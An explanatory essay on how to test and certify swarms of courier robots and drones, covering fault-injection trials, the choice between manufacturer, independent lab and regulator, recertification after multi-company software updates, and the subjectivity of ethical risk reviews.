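Trials cannot confirm very demanding targets. Giacomossi and colleagues' target of less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours would take 30 million flight hours to confirm, or about 3,400 years with one drone flying day and night. The CAA also warns that flight hours cannot accurately assess some systems, including software, and recommends methods such as model checking for these.

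Testers can learn faster by causing faults on purpose. They could switch off the main radio, break a tenth of the stop receivers or send 30 couriers into a closed street. If the swarm responds safely to 59 randomly chosen faults in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would respond safely to at least 95 percent of such faults. This can take weeks rather than years, but it covers only the faults that testers thought to include.

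### Who should do the checking?

A manufacturer's own declaration is cheap and quick, and the manufacturer knows the design best. This works for a test that an inspector can easily repeat, such as measuring how far one courier robot travels before it stops. It works less well for a swarm test, because the manufacturer chooses the number of robots, the streets and the faults for the test, and loses money if the swarm fails.

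An independent laboratory has less reason than the manufacturer to choose easy test conditions. But the manufacturer usually pays the laboratory and can go to a more lenient one next time. Few laboratories have space for 200 robots, and a test on an empty site is weak evidence of how a swarm will behave in a crowded market. An independent team could instead supervise trials in the district where the swarm will operate, starting at night with a few robots.

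A regulator can refuse permission. It can also consider the robots together with the district around them, including other companies' robots. Approval takes longer, though, and the regulator may not have enough engineers to look beyond the manufacturer's own evidence.

Aviation regulators combine these methods and ask for more evidence as the risk grows. In one of the CAA's examples, an operator permitted to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre could be allowed to fly over areas with up to 5,000 after flying for 3,000 hours without losing control. The French company Thales plans to take its long-range drone from SAIL III to higher levels in steps, according to *UAS100 long-range drone system boosted by EASA Design Verification Report milestone*. EASA is the European Union's aviation safety regulator.

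For couriers, manufacturers could declare the results of tests on single robots, an independent team could run the group trials, and the city could decide how many robots to allow at each step. Existing drone tests would need adapting for the group trials, because the ASTM reliability standard that the CAA suggests as guidance is for low-risk drones, with no more than 20 aircraft per pilot.

### Who recertifies a swarm that changes?

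Under the CAA's guidance, a designer who changes a drone after a failed test must analyse whether the earlier test hours still count, and may have to repeat some or all of them. If an operator's drone differs from the one the designer tested, the designer must confirm that the results still apply. This works when there is one designer, but in a district with courier robots from four companies, each company can vouch only for its own.

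The outdoor drone trials show why a swarm should be retested as a group after even a helpful update. Phillips and colleagues found that a calculation with a limit of 5 milliseconds sometimes took 16, because the program started another round whenever any time was left. They corrected this, and the calculation then took about 5. In the later flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, up from less than 1 second. The update may not have caused the delay, but testing the calculation alone would not have revealed it.

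Repeating every test after every update is impossible. If four companies each update their software once a month, there are 48 updates a year, and even a 19-day trial for each would take two and a half years in total. Mixed versions add to the work, because if each company might be using either of two versions, the swarm has 16 possible combinations. A fifth company adds four new pairs of makers to test. Testing pairs would still not reveal a problem that occurs only when four robots meet at a crossing.

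One organisation should therefore hold the certificate for the whole swarm and decide what each change requires. If a single company operates all the robots, it could hold the certificate under the regulator's supervision. If several companies do, the city could appoint the certificate holder. A new colour for the warning light might need only a declaration, while a change to braking, spacing or radio messages would need a group trial. The company making the change should not make the final decision about its category, since it would save money by calling every update minor.

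Two methods could reduce retesting. Giacomossi and colleagues would certify a separate safety monitor on each drone to a high standard and the swarm software to a lower one, so that engineers could revise the software without having the monitor approved again. The swarm would still need a group trial, because such monitors can miss failures that involve several robots. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a statistical method for driverless cars that gives some credit for earlier tests when conditions change, for example from winter to summer. Assessors have to state how confident they are that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones. After a software update, that confidence would have to come from a careful review of the change.

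Operators can also install an update on five robots first, then on 50, then on all of them. This limits the damage from a bad update, but for a while the swarm runs two versions of the software, so the trial has to include that mixture too.

### Are checklists and boards too subjective to be standards?

Two teams could answer the same ten questions and reach opposite conclusions. A manufacturer could complete the checklist as a formality, and a board might approve whatever its most persuasive member wanted. Winfield and colleagues admit that ethical risk assessment is "a subjective process" that succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively, and a court or an inspector would have trouble enforcing a requirement to think creatively.

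Supporters can reply that the subjective part comes before the test and need not replace it. Someone has to imagine a blocked fire exit before anyone can write a rule about it. AERoS turned that risk into a limit on how many robots may enter a marked zone, which anyone with a camera can check. An inspector can also verify much of the process, such as whether residents attended the review, whether each risk has a remedy and a test, and whether the operator carried out the board's orders.

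This reply is convincing for physical hazards, but less so for trust or dignity, which are hard to express as a limit. Readers can also overlook the judgement involved in choosing an exact number. Abeywickrama and colleagues based their thresholds on what was realistic for their robots, not on what visitors would accept. A standard should therefore require developers to publish the reason for each limit.

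A regulator could also measure how subjective an assessment is by having two teams assess the same swarm separately. If one team finds 12 serious risks, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, a method that biologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of about 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two teams found 14 between them, so they probably missed about one. If only 3 risks were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, and the regulator would have good reason to order another assessment before allowing any robots on the street.
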